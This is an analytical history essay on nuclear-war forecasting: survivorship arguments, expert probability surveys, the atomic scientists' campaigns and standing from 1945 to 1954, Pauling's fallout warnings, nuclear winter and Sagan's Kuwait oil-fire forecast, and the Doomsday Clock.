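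Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that people could never have observed their own extinction, so their survival is no evidence of how likely extinction was. Others reply with an example popularized by John Leslie, in which fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same logic, people who are alive after 81 years have some reason to think that the danger was low.

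The dispute matters little if most nuclear wars would leave survivors, and they probably would. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* concludes that such a war would be a global catastrophe but would not end humanity. For the first decade or so, the arsenals were also far too small to do that.

Suppose the true risk of nuclear war was 5 percent a year, which gives a 1.6 percent chance of 81 years without one, and one nuclear war in ten would have killed everyone. Then 1.7 percent of the histories in which people still exist would be free of nuclear war. If half of all nuclear wars killed everyone, the figure would be 3.1 percent. A stricter version of the argument also gives less weight to histories with fewer people. If every war killed 80 percent of humanity, Lundgren's figure for a war followed by a nuclear winter, the 1.6 percent would become about 7 percent. Survivorship can therefore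 make a high estimate somewhat easier to defend, but it doesn't justify the claim that war was nearly certain.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The atomic scientists' warnings may have helped prevent the nuclear war they described, so the absence of that war doesn't show that the warnings were wrong. Similarly, a sign warning of ice on a bridge is not a false alarm if nobody crashes because every driver slowed down.

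The historian Lawrence Wittner makes the broadest case for this in *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, his history of the disarmament movement. He argues that public protest, which the scientists helped to start, made leaders more reluctant to use the bomb and pushed governments into arms control agreements they would not otherwise have made. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a decent country doesn't use. In her view, fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States held back against enemies who had no bomb. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, cites her work to support the view that nuclear use has come to seem off-limits.

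Public opinion fits this account. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 percent of Americans thought it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area. That is easy to say in peacetime, though, and the answers don't show what the same people would accept while losing a war. Doctors still rely on the idea that warnings help. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that the taboo gains strength when people recognize the evidence of what a nuclear war would do.

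Mueller argues that the warnings prevented nothing, because the great powers had no wish to fight a third world war. He also thinks that nuclear alarm has done harm. In his view, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have made some regimes want them more, and the wars and sanctions those efforts inspired have led to far more deaths than all nuclear explosions combined. Even if that count is wrong, a false warning about nuclear weapons can do serious harm.

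Anyone whose predicted disaster did not happen can say that the warning was heeded, so the claim needs evidence that governments did what the forecaster asked, and did it because of the warning. Governments did not meet the scientists' main request, since they established neither international control nor a world government. The case is stronger for the scientists' smaller requests. Public alarm contributed to the 1963 test ban, but the ban mainly reduced fallout. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a better example because it dealt directly with the danger of misunderstanding. Szilard had proposed one to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1960, but the two governments set it up only after the Cuban crisis had frightened them.

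Tannenwald is probably right that there is a taboo against using nuclear weapons, and the scientists probably helped create it by describing what one bomb does to a city. The forecast that war was inevitable added nothing to that description, and it may have encouraged the fatalism that worried Szilard in 1947.

### Current estimates

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, is the largest survey of specialists. It asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 experts and 1 percent among 41 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. A sample of the American public said 10 percent.

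The experts' answers also show what they think the risk depends on. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. Experts expected a secure communications network linking the leaders of all the nuclear powers to cut the risk by a quarter, but they gave the network only a 15 percent chance of being built.

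The table converts several estimates to yearly rates, as though the risk were constant.

| Estimate | Event | Chance each year | Chance of 81 quiet years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, Williams and colleagues | 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |
| Experts, same survey | 10 million deaths | 0.26% | 81% |
| American public, same survey | 10 million deaths | 0.5% | 65% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% | 44% |
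| Lundgren, for the Cold War | Nuclear war | 1.3% to 2.1% | 35% to 18% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% | 16% |

The highest of these figures is more than forty times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different events, and a single explosion is more likely than 10 million deaths. But 81 years without a nuclear attack don't rule out any of the figures, so people choose between them mainly by how they judge past crises and near misses.

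Even on the same question, the experts' median answer was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. The superforecasters' answer deserves some weight because of their record, but that record comes from questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars.

Expert opinion also shifts quickly. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 geopolitical experts, conducted for the Atlantic Council in late 2025. It found that 78 percent expected no use of nuclear weapons in the next ten years, up from 52 percent a year earlier. The share who expected Russia to use one fell from 26 percent to 15. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist who commented on the results, thought people might have become less worried about Ukraine. Yet 85 percent expected more countries to get nuclear weapons, and about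 40 percent expected another world war. The fact that 22 percent of respondents expected nuclear use does not mean that its probability is 22 percent.

Other specialists think the danger is growing. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a Harvard lecture from September 2026, Matthew Bunn points to the end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, the growth of China's arsenal, and the air and missile fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also finds that the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising. The Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (November 2026) stands at 85 seconds to midnight, but it is a symbol and can't be converted into a probability.

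### Telling bad forecasts from lucky ones

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects several forecasts with numbers and deadlines from the autumn of 2022, when Russia was losing ground in Ukraine. Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave a 16 percent chance that Russia would explode a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments, said 5 percent. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17 percent. Russia did not explode a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and there was no global nuclear war.

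That outcome is weak evidence of who was right. Good Judgment gave a quiet year a 95 percent chance and Samotsvety gave it 84 percent, so the outcome favors Good Judgment by a factor of only 1.13. It would take about 24 separate forecasts like this, all followed by quiet, to favor Good Judgment by 20 to 1. A forecaster who gives an event a 16 percent chance can be judged fairly only on many forecasts, most of them about other things.

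According to Bunn, American intelligence agencies made a more alarming forecast that year, estimating a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never got that far, so the forecast was never tested.

We don't need a long record to judge a forecaster who calls a war "certain" or "almost inevitable", because one failure is enough to count against them. According to Mueller, the director of the CIA predicted before China's first bomb test in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable". China got the bomb, and more than sixty years have passed without that war, so its absence can't be explained by people heeding the warning.

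Snow said it was certain that nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. The Cuban crisis came two years later, so his forecast failed partly through luck. But even if Kennedy was right to put the odds of war at one in three, there was a two-in-three chance of getting through that crisis. The decade was dangerous, as Snow had warned, but he was wrong to call the outcome certain.

Szilard's 1961 forecast is harder to dismiss, because the Cuban crisis fell within the two years he was worried about. If Kennedy's estimate of the odds was about right, Szilard was right to expect a grave danger but exaggerated it, whereas he was badly wrong if Bundy's estimate was about right.

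## What the forecasts did to the scientists' standing, 1945 to 1954

The atomic scientists had warned since 1945 that the American monopoly would be short, so the Soviet test of August 1949 should have helped them. They still had a good deal of standing in the 1950s, meaning that people respected them and listened to them. But the movement's influence, meaning how often the government did what the scientists asked, had peaked in the summer of 1946, three years before the Soviet test.

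At first the atomic scientists had the subject of the bomb almost to themselves. Frederick Dunn, a Yale political scientist who doubted their plans for controlling it, admitted in a February 1946 draft of the book by Brodie and colleagues that most political analysts had "lapsed into a discreet silence" after a few early attempts, while the scientists were making extraordinary efforts to rouse the public.

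### The fight over civilian control

For two months after Hiroshima, the scientists said little in public because the War Department had asked them to keep quiet. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, dates the end of their silence to 3 October 1945, when the May-Johnson bill reached Congress. The scientists feared the bill would keep nuclear physics under military control and wartime secrecy.

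Garisto writes that the scientists who went to Washington met senators three times a week and wined and dined them. Before the end of November, Truman withdrew his support for the bill. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced another bill, meant to keep the military from controlling atomic energy. After months of amendments, it became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

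Most of the people who defeated the May-Johnson bill were young and unknown. Of the 23 delegates at the Federation's Washington office in November 1945, only six were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, their most famous colleague, supported the bill, so the movement's first success was partly a defeat for him.

The scientists' campaign against the May-Johnson bill only half succeeded. After a spy case in February 1946, Congress tightened the secrecy rules in McMahon's bill, and opponents suggested that scientists who objected might be spies themselves. The final act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, a harsher penalty than any in the May-Johnson bill.

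Of these two arguments, only the one against secrecy relied heavily on the scientists' forecasts, because there is less point in keeping research secret if other countries will soon repeat it. The scientists lost that argument. They won the one for civilian control, which would have been just as strong if the Soviets had needed twenty years to build a bomb.

The scientists had even less effect on international control. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) found no evidence that their lobbying persuaded Truman to open negotiations. Only one cabinet member, Henry Wallace, seems to have listened to such groups and agreed with them. Graham attributes Truman's decision to pressure from the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and to polls in which at least 70 percent of Americans favored the idea.

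Oppenheimer had a chance to persuade Truman in person on 25 October 1945. Truman told him that the Soviets would never develop a bomb. Oppenheimer, too upset to argue, replied that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later told Dean Acheson that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer in his office again, and in 1946 he was still calling him a "cry-baby scientist". Melillo, in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, thinks that this meeting deprived the United States of a sane nuclear policy. That overstates the effect of one conversation, since three weeks later Truman signed the declaration with Britain and Canada that accepted most of the scientists' diagnosis.

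### What Americans believed in 1946

The best evidence of how the public responded to the scientists' message comes from a nationwide survey in the summer of 1946. A committee of the Social Science Research Council planned interviews for June and August, before and after the navy's July atomic tests at Bikini atoll. Cornell University published the full results as *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs*. Eberhart (1947) summarized them in the *Bulletin*, drawing mostly on intensive interviews in which people gave reasons for their answers.

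| Question | What people answered |
|---|---|
| How long before other countries can make the bomb? | 2 percent said never, and 5 percent said ten years or "a long time". At least a quarter couldn't say. Most of the rest thought it would not be very long |
| Can the United States develop a defense? | A quarter said there was no defense. Well over a third expected one before other countries had the bomb. A third had no opinion |
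| Should the United Nations control the bomb? | An overwhelming majority of those asked said no |
| How worried are you about the bomb? | Half were not worried at all, and many others very little. A quarter were worried |

Ninety-eight percent of Americans had heard of the bomb, and most of those with an opinion accepted that other countries would soon have it. Some may have believed this without any help from scientists. In September 1945 pollsters had asked about it in two versions, one of which said that most scientists expected other countries to work out the secret within ten years. Graham reports that mentioning the scientists raised agreement by only five percentage points, but about four in five people already agreed, so the scientists' authority could not have added much.

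Far fewer people believed the claim that there was no defense against the bomb, even among those who knew a fair amount about world affairs. They reasoned that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defense, and that the United States "always keeps ahead". The scientists' prestige therefore made one of their main warnings harder to believe.

Most people who opposed United Nations control had just told the interviewer that other countries could soon build the bomb. Many of them saw no connection between the two answers. They took the proposal to mean giving away the secret, and one-third of all those interviewed couldn't say what the United Nations was for, even in the most general terms.

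Public support for international control depended heavily on how the poll question was worded. Melillo reports that in October 1945 only 17 percent of Americans wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the Security Council. Graham found the same resistance in every poll that mentioned sharing the secret. Yet in March 1946, 72 percent said that the world organization should pass and enforce a law against any country making atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, followed the polls closely, while the scientists mostly ignored them. The scientists spent much of their time explaining that international control did not mean "sharing the secret," as its opponents called it.

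The scientists had assumed that people who understood the danger would worry about it and therefore support international control. But the half of the public who weren't worried were only slightly more optimistic about foreign bombs and American defenses than the quarter who were. Only one in seven of the unworried gave a reason for thinking that the bomb was no threat. Most of the others thought that worrying was useless or that it was the government's job. One man who picked apples for a dollar a bushel said "Let it come" and didn't see why he should worry about the bomb.

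Some people took comfort from the warnings because they thought no government would dare start a war if every country faced destruction. Bernard Brodie was making roughly the same argument at Yale. Eberhart thought these people probably hoped this more than they believed it, but it was a reasonable conclusion to draw from what the scientists had told them.

### Whether the fear campaign backfired

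In February 1946 Higinbotham asked the War Advertising Council, which arranged free publicity for public causes, to run a national campaign about atomic energy. The campaign's announcements ran from late summer on popular radio programs, including Bob Hope's and *Amos 'n' Andy*. A November announcement told listeners that ignorance about the atom was a keg of dynamite "and you're sitting on it", and advised them to learn what leading scientists had to say.

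Melillo thinks the campaign failed because it frightened people without telling them what to do. The 1946 survey supports this, since so many people said there was no use worrying about something they couldn't help. The scientists disagreed among themselves about the message and couldn't raise enough money for a pamphlet to go with the broadcasts. Even a better campaign seems unlikely to have produced an agreement, because the Soviet government would also have had to accept one.

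The historian Paul Boyer thought that the fear campaign had done worse than fail. In his view, Americans whom the scientists had frightened were more likely to want a bigger arsenal than a world authority to take it away. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, describes three waves of nuclear fear, and two of them give his argument mixed support. President Reagan undercut the disarmament campaign of the early 1980s by promising a missile shield, so fear ended up helping a new weapons program. But Boyer also credits fear of radioactive fallout with a crucial part in bringing about the 1963 test ban. People who feared fallout could ask for something simple, which was for governments to stop testing in the open air. (Graham thinks fallout mattered less to the treaty than most historians do.)

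Support for building bombs rose as the scientists' warnings spread, which is what we would expect if Boyer was right about the 1940s. Opposition fell from about half the public in autumn 1945 to about a quarter in November 1946, though the pollsters changed their questions over that time.

But Americans were also losing trust in the Soviet Union. During the war, almost half had usually expected the Soviets to cooperate with the United States afterwards. The average percentage fell to the mid-30s in 1946 and the low 20s from 1947 to 1949. The National Opinion Research Center's *The Climate of Opinion in the United States and Other Countries* (1947) reports that 54 percent thought Russia wanted to spread communism, while 26 percent thought it wasn't particularly interested. People who distrusted the Soviets had a reason to want more bombs whether or not physicists had frightened them. Only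 a quarter of Americans admitted to being worried about the bomb in 1946, which is a small share to explain such a large change.

The Soviet test is a better check. If fear of the bomb turned people against international control, support for it should have dropped in October 1949, just after they learned that the Soviets had the bomb. Graham reprints a set of questions that pollsters asked three times about whether people would favor international control if it meant particular sacrifices.

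| If control meant that the United States had to | In favor, February 1947 | October 1947 | October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit United Nations inspectors | 67% | 79% | 77% |
| Stop making atomic bombs | 53% | 59% | 68% |
| Hand its atomic factories to an international agency | 51% | 55% | 54% |
| Give the agency all the information it needed | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Destroy the bombs it had | 39% | 40% | 57% |

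Support for destroying the bombs rose by 17 points between October 1947 and October 1949. Some of the increase probably came from the wording, since in 1949 the pollsters added that all other countries would have to do the same. The question about inspectors had always mentioned other countries, and support for inspection fell by two points. The Soviet test clearly didn't turn Americans against international control, though it may not have made them keener on it.

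The polls make Boyer's argument unlikely as an account of the general public, but they don't refute it completely, because people could want both more bombs and an agreement.

His argument works better for officials. According to Graham, the officials who decided how to respond to the Soviet test all assumed that the public would become hysterical, and this assumption was a major reason for enlarging the stockpile and building the hydrogen bomb. The public did not become hysterical. Eberhart had made a similar mistake in 1947, when she wrote that a threatening incident would certainly produce a strong public reaction. The scientists' campaign may have helped persuade officials that the public was more frightened than it was.

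### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

When Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949, everyone could see that one of the scientists' main forecasts had come true. The following winter was therefore a rough test of whether accurate forecasts earn influence. If they do, officials should have listened to scientists more than they had before.

At the end of October the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, considered a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed it, mainly because they thought a bomb of unlimited power would be a weapon for killing whole populations. They still gave a concerted effort a "better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years". This was a good forecast, since the United States tested a hydrogen device in three. Truman ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January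 1950.

This experiment has flaws. The Soviet test also changed the military situation, which would have pushed Truman toward bigger weapons no matter who had predicted it. And the advisers of 1949 were mostly different people from the forecasters of 1945. Oppenheimer had recently expected the Soviets to take much longer. In a radio discussion of the hydrogen bomb with Bethe and others in February 1950, Seitz recalled that some scientists had been "pretty sure" the Soviets would have an atomic bomb about then, but that the feeling was not very widespread.

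Truman was also choosing between scientists. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, were pressing hard for the hydrogen bomb. Seitz said that scientists' opinions varied widely in 1950, whereas they had been nearly unanimous in 1939 and 1940. He said that one large group feared the United States was falling behind a Soviet Union that was rearming perhaps three times as fast. Szilard replied that scientists could easily agree on the need for bargaining power, but many couldn't see what the country was bargaining for.

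He had identified a real weakness. In 1946 the scientists could offer international control as an alternative to an arms race, but by 1949 hardly anyone thought the Soviets would accept it. The advisory committee could suggest only that the United States hold back and hope its example would have some influence. After the decision, twelve physicists, including Bethe and Seitz, asked only that the government promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, and it never made that promise.

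The 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb was mostly secret, which also made the scientists' public reputation less useful. They had beaten the May-Johnson bill by talking openly to senators and reporters. Now a few dozen people with clearances were arguing over classified reports, and even some opponents of the weapon preferred secrecy. Before the decision, Bethe opposed public discussion because the Soviets would learn from it that Americans thought the bomb was feasible.

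Loyalty investigations weakened the movement but can't explain this defeat, because Truman's advisers had clearances and plenty of access and still lost. The British didn't arrest Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos, until two days after Truman's decision. Drueding traces the investigations back to the summer of 1946, when the scientists' public information committee fired its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied a political motive, but FBI documents show that it wanted to rid itself of any possible communist influence. From 1947, politically active scientists had growing trouble getting clearances. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Edward Condon of associating with spies, and although nobody ever proved anything against him, the suspicion followed him for the rest of his career. Scientists' groups began telling members to keep political opinions separate from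 scientific facts, as Teller had wanted in 1945. By 1950 the movement was short of money and had largely shut down.

Hostility toward the Soviet Union best explains what happened to the scientists' standing. It had ruined the chances of international control by the end of 1946, and it made American restraint look foolish in 1949. It also allowed supporters of the hydrogen bomb to use the scientists' own method of warning of catastrophe. In November 1949 Senator McMahon, who had championed the scientists three years earlier, wrote to Truman that if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The scientists had been saying much the same about a world without international control.

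Public opinion could probably have supported a different decision on the hydrogen bomb. Shortly before Truman's announcement, 49 percent of Americans wanted to try again for an agreement with Russia before making the bomb. Soon afterwards, 69 percent wanted to try again for an agreement. Only the first question asked people to put off the bomb, so the rise may not be the dramatic change of mind that Graham presents. Nearly half the public was willing to wait, which is a lot for a country that had just lost its nuclear monopoly. But Graham finds that presidents could usually ignore support at that level.

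### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and political grounds and had claimed that it wasn't feasible. The claim about feasibility is hard to reconcile with his committee's forecast that the weapon would probably take less than five years.

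A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Its lawyer, Roger Robb, asked Oppenheimer to account for his old judgments, including the 1948 letter about the Soviet bomb. Robb also asked when Oppenheimer's moral objections to the hydrogen bomb had begun, since he had supported research on it during the war. Oppenheimer answered that they began when he realized that the United States would tend to use any weapon it had.

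The hearing was not a fair test of anyone's record, though it is fair to ask an adviser about forecasts that went wrong. General Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the rules then in force. Groves's own public forecast of the Soviet bomb had been off by as much as sixteen years, but nobody's clearance depended on that mistake. Much of the CIA had also forecast the Soviet bomb poorly, and the government did not dismiss them for it.

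The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. It found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the result four to one and said it relied on his character and associations rather than his opinions. Henry Smyth, who wrote the Smyth Report, dissented. The requirement to consider a person's character, associations and loyalty came from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which the scientists' movement had fought for.

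Oppenheimer never regained his official influence, but he kept his standing. Many physicists treated him as a martyr and avoided Teller, who had testified against him. In 1963 the government gave him the Enrico Fermi Award, one of its highest honors for nuclear scientists, and in 2022 it formally withdrew the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance.

### What being right was worth

"Forewarned—But Not Forearmed", an editorial on the Soviet test by the *Bulletin*'s editor, Rabinowitch, claimed credit for the forecast but admitted that it had changed nothing. He was more critical of the scientists in "Five Years After", an essay of January 1951, where he conceded that they had tried to frighten people into being rational and had driven many of them to simple fear or hatred instead.

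Rabinowitch made Boyer's argument before him and, like Boyer, was probably too severe. Most Americans in 1946 weren't very frightened, and those who came to hate the Soviet Union could point to Czechoslovakia and Berlin. But he was right that the warnings hadn't made people more willing to give up the secret of the bomb.

The forecast about the Soviet bomb earned the scientists little credit with the public, because most people already believed it. In October 1945, when pollsters asked which countries were likely to build a bomb first, 40 percent named Russia and another 29 percent named Germany, which was under Allied occupation. Generals and intelligence analysts had been the most wrong about the date, but the public mostly couldn't see their errors, and so had little reason to credit the scientists with unusual foresight.

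The scientists' accurate forecast in 1945 of what Soviet physicists could do may even have weakened their case with officials. If the Soviets could build an atomic bomb in four years, they could probably build a hydrogen bomb soon as well. Before deciding in 1950 whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. When they said yes, he concluded that he had no choice and overruled the scientists who wanted to hold back.

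Being right doesn't seem to have hurt the scientists' standing either. Their movement was losing influence by 1947, before anyone could know whose predicted date for a Soviet bomb was correct, and the loyalty investigators cared about people's friends and politics rather than their forecasts. If the Soviets had taken until 1960 to build a bomb, the scientists would have looked foolish, but they would still have won the fight for civilian control in 1946 and lost the one for international control.

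## Whether later failed warnings cost the people who gave them

By 1954 events had settled only a few of the atomic scientists' forecasts, and the results had hardly changed how people treated them. Scientists went on to warn about fallout, the climate after a nuclear war, and the nearness of catastrophe in general. Some of these warnings failed in public, so we can examine how the failures affected the people who gave them.

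### Pauling and fallout

The chemist Linus Pauling had belonged to Einstein's Emergency Committee. In May 1957 he, the biologist Barry Commoner, and Edward Condon, the physicist who had warned about bombs under candy-store counters, wrote a petition against nuclear tests. More than 9,000 scientists had signed it by January 1958, when Pauling took it to the United Nations. The petition said that every added amount of radiation harms people's health all over the world and damages their genes, so that more children will be born with serious defects.

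In his Nobel lecture of December 1963, Pauling estimated that the nuclear tests carried out by then would eventually cause gross defects in about 1.6 million children and the deaths of about 16 million embryos, babies and older children. He attributed more than nine-tenths of this harm to carbon-14, which decays so slowly that the deaths would be spread over thousands of years.

The general claim that fallout reached everyone held up well. Researchers in St. Louis collected some 300,000 baby teeth and found that radioactive strontium in them had risen with the testing. The claim about cancer probably held up too. In a 2006 article in *American Scientist*, Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land estimated that fallout would kill about 11,000 Americans through cancer. They also estimated that the Nevada tests alone would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer, most of them curable,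 though the number could be anywhere from 11,000 to 212,000.

These estimates assume, as Pauling did, that even a tiny dose carries a tiny risk. Mueller objects that agencies have extrapolated from high doses to low ones without conclusive evidence that this is valid, and he cites a 2000 government audit in support. Most radiation experts still think the assumption is reasonable, but nobody can check it directly, because 11,000 extra deaths can't be detected among the tens of millions of Americans who would die of cancer anyway. Edward Teller, who debated Pauling on television in 1958, said the risk to any one person was too small to matter. Both men could be right, because a very small risk to each of 200 million people can still add up to thousands of deaths.

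The claim about defective children has held up worst. Researchers have followed more than 70,000 children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors and found no clear increase in birth defects, even though many of the parents received far larger doses than fallout gave anyone in St. Louis. Radiation does cause inherited damage in mice, so the effect in people may be real but small. Pauling's forecast of 16 million deaths was probably a large exaggeration, but it covered thousands of years, and nobody will ever be able to count the deaths.

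Fallout influenced the test ban, though historians disagree about how much. When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television in July 1963, he talked about children with leukemia and said that the danger from fallout was "not a statistical issue". This was close to Pauling's argument. But Kennedy had other reasons, above all the Cuban missile crisis the year before, and he could get a ban on atmospheric testing without inspectors on Soviet soil.

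Pauling did suffer for his campaign. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had gathered signatures for him, and he refused to give them. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1963, *Life* magazine called it "a weird insult from Norway". He had already given up the chair of the chemistry division at the California Institute of Technology under pressure, and he left the institute soon after the prize. His critics punished him for his politics, as the loyalty investigators had punished Condon, and hardly anyone held his numbers on birth defects against him. The evidence against those numbers appeared slowly, in technical journals, and by then the treaty was in force.

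### Nuclear winter and the oil fires in Kuwait

In December 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a paper in *Science* about how smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would affect the climate. In their main case, a war fought with 5,000 megatons, the smoke would block most of the sunlight for weeks, and temperatures in the middle of the continents would fall to between −15 and −25 °C. They thought even 100 megatons dropped on cities might be enough to cause this effect, which they called nuclear winter.

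Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to warm the land. When other scientists added these, the predicted cooling shrank. By 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider gave the most apocalyptic conclusions a "vanishingly low level of probability", but they still thought milder cooling could ruin harvests. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an Arms Control Association article, that the large studies of the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the general idea.

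Nuclear winter can't be tested without a nuclear war, but in January 1991 Sagan made a forecast that could be tested. Iraq was threatening to burn the oil wells of occupied Kuwait, and he said on the television program *Nightline* that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the possible effect to that of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which had led to a "year without a summer". S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist on the same program, expected the smoke to rise about 3,000 feet and rain out within three to five days.

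Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells, and crews put out the last in November. Measurements from research aircraft showed that the smoke rose higher than Singer had expected, but most of it stayed below about 20,000 feet, where the weather soon removed it. Sagan himself wrote in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995) that it was pitch black at noon over the Persian Gulf and 4 to 6 °C colder. He added that little smoke reached the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, and that "Asia was spared".

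Sagan's forecast counts as partly right under the scoring rules used here, because the effects near the fires did occur. That score is generous, since people had paid attention to the forecast because of the danger to harvests in South Asia, and Singer, not Sagan, was right about that.

The failed forecast about Kuwait is weaker evidence against nuclear winter than it seems. The wells burned as hundreds of separate fires scattered over the desert, whereas a burning city could produce one huge column of hot air that carries smoke much higher. Sagan's group had also argued that sunlight would heat dark smoke and lift it further. This happened in 2017, when smoke from forest fires in British Columbia entered the lower stratosphere at about 12 kilometers and climbed to 23 kilometers within two months. But Sagan had himself invited the comparison with Kuwait, so it was fair for other people to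 make it.

Critics were still citing Sagan's failed forecast about the Kuwait oil fires years later. In a 2003 lecture, the novelist Michael Crichton called it a "media embarrassment" and recalled Sagan's remark that the danger was likely enough to affect the war plans. Crichton was mainly attacking the scientific consensus on global warming, which had nothing to do with the oil fires. He used one wrong forecast, which any listener could understand, to cast doubt on a whole field.

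But Sagan's opponents were attacking him before Kuwait. According to Ross, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had accused the nuclear winter group in the 1980s of playing politics, and Teller had called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller said there were too many uncertainties to know whether the climate would cool, though he did not deny that it might.

There is little evidence that the failed warning hurt Sagan personally. Members of the National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him in 1992, the year after the fires, but people who knew about the vote mostly blamed resentment of his fame. Two years later the academy gave him its medal for the use of science in the public good. Research on nuclear winter faded for nearly two decades after 1991. Ross attributes this to the end of the Cold War. That is a more likely cause than the failed warning, because scientists returned to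 the subject in 2007, when they began to worry about smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan.

### Where the climate science stands

The latest official assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), leaves the dispute open. Congress ordered the review in 2021, and the committee did no modeling of its own. It traced the chain of effects from the explosions through the fires, smoke, climate and crops to society, and pointed out that uncertainty builds up at every step. The uncertainty is especially large about the fires and about how people would behave afterwards. Nobody knows how well a modern city would burn, how much soot it would give off or how high the soot would rise.

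The committee also thought many older studies had assumed too large a war. Some used tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed that modelers start from four cases, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead.

According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole world substantially, but they disagree about whether it would get there. University scientists mostly think it would, and some have calculated that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the earth as much as the last ice age did. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross sides with the university scientists and suspects the laboratories of protecting their interest in nuclear weapons. His suspicion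 is reasonable, but it doesn't show how high soot would rise, and he admits that the university scientists weren't politically neutral either. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

Sagan's group was therefore probably right about the mechanism and wrong about the temperatures in its main case. Congress and the United Nations have still taken the subject seriously despite a wrong forecast about Kuwait.

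### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first put a clock on its cover in June 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight because it looked good there. Midnight came to stand for nuclear war, and later for any catastrophe people might bring on themselves.

| Period | Minutes to midnight, with the year of each change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
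| 1947–1960 | 7 (1947), 3 (1949), 2 (1953), 7 (1960) | The Soviet bomb and the hydrogen bomb, then signs of cooperation |
| 1963–1974 | 12 (1963), 7 (1968), 10 (1969), 12 (1972), 9 (1974) | Treaties moved it back. Regional wars and new nuclear powers moved it forward |
| 1980–1991 | 7 (1980), 4 (1981), 3 (1984), 6 (1988), 10 (1990), 17 (1991) | Renewed hostility, then the end of the Cold War |
| 1995–2012 | 14 (1995), 9 (1998), 7 (2002), 5 (2007), 6 (2010), 5 (2012) | Tests in South Asia and North Korea, loose nuclear material, climate change |
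| 2015–2026 | 3 (2015), 2½ (2017), 2 (2018), 1⅔ (2020), 1½ (2023), 89 seconds (2025), 85 seconds (2026) | New weapons, the war in Ukraine, climate change, biology, AI |

The historian Alex Wellerstein told Kelvey (2023), in *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?*, that the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the Doomsday Clock by himself for its first quarter of a century, until his death in 1973. A board of experts then took over.

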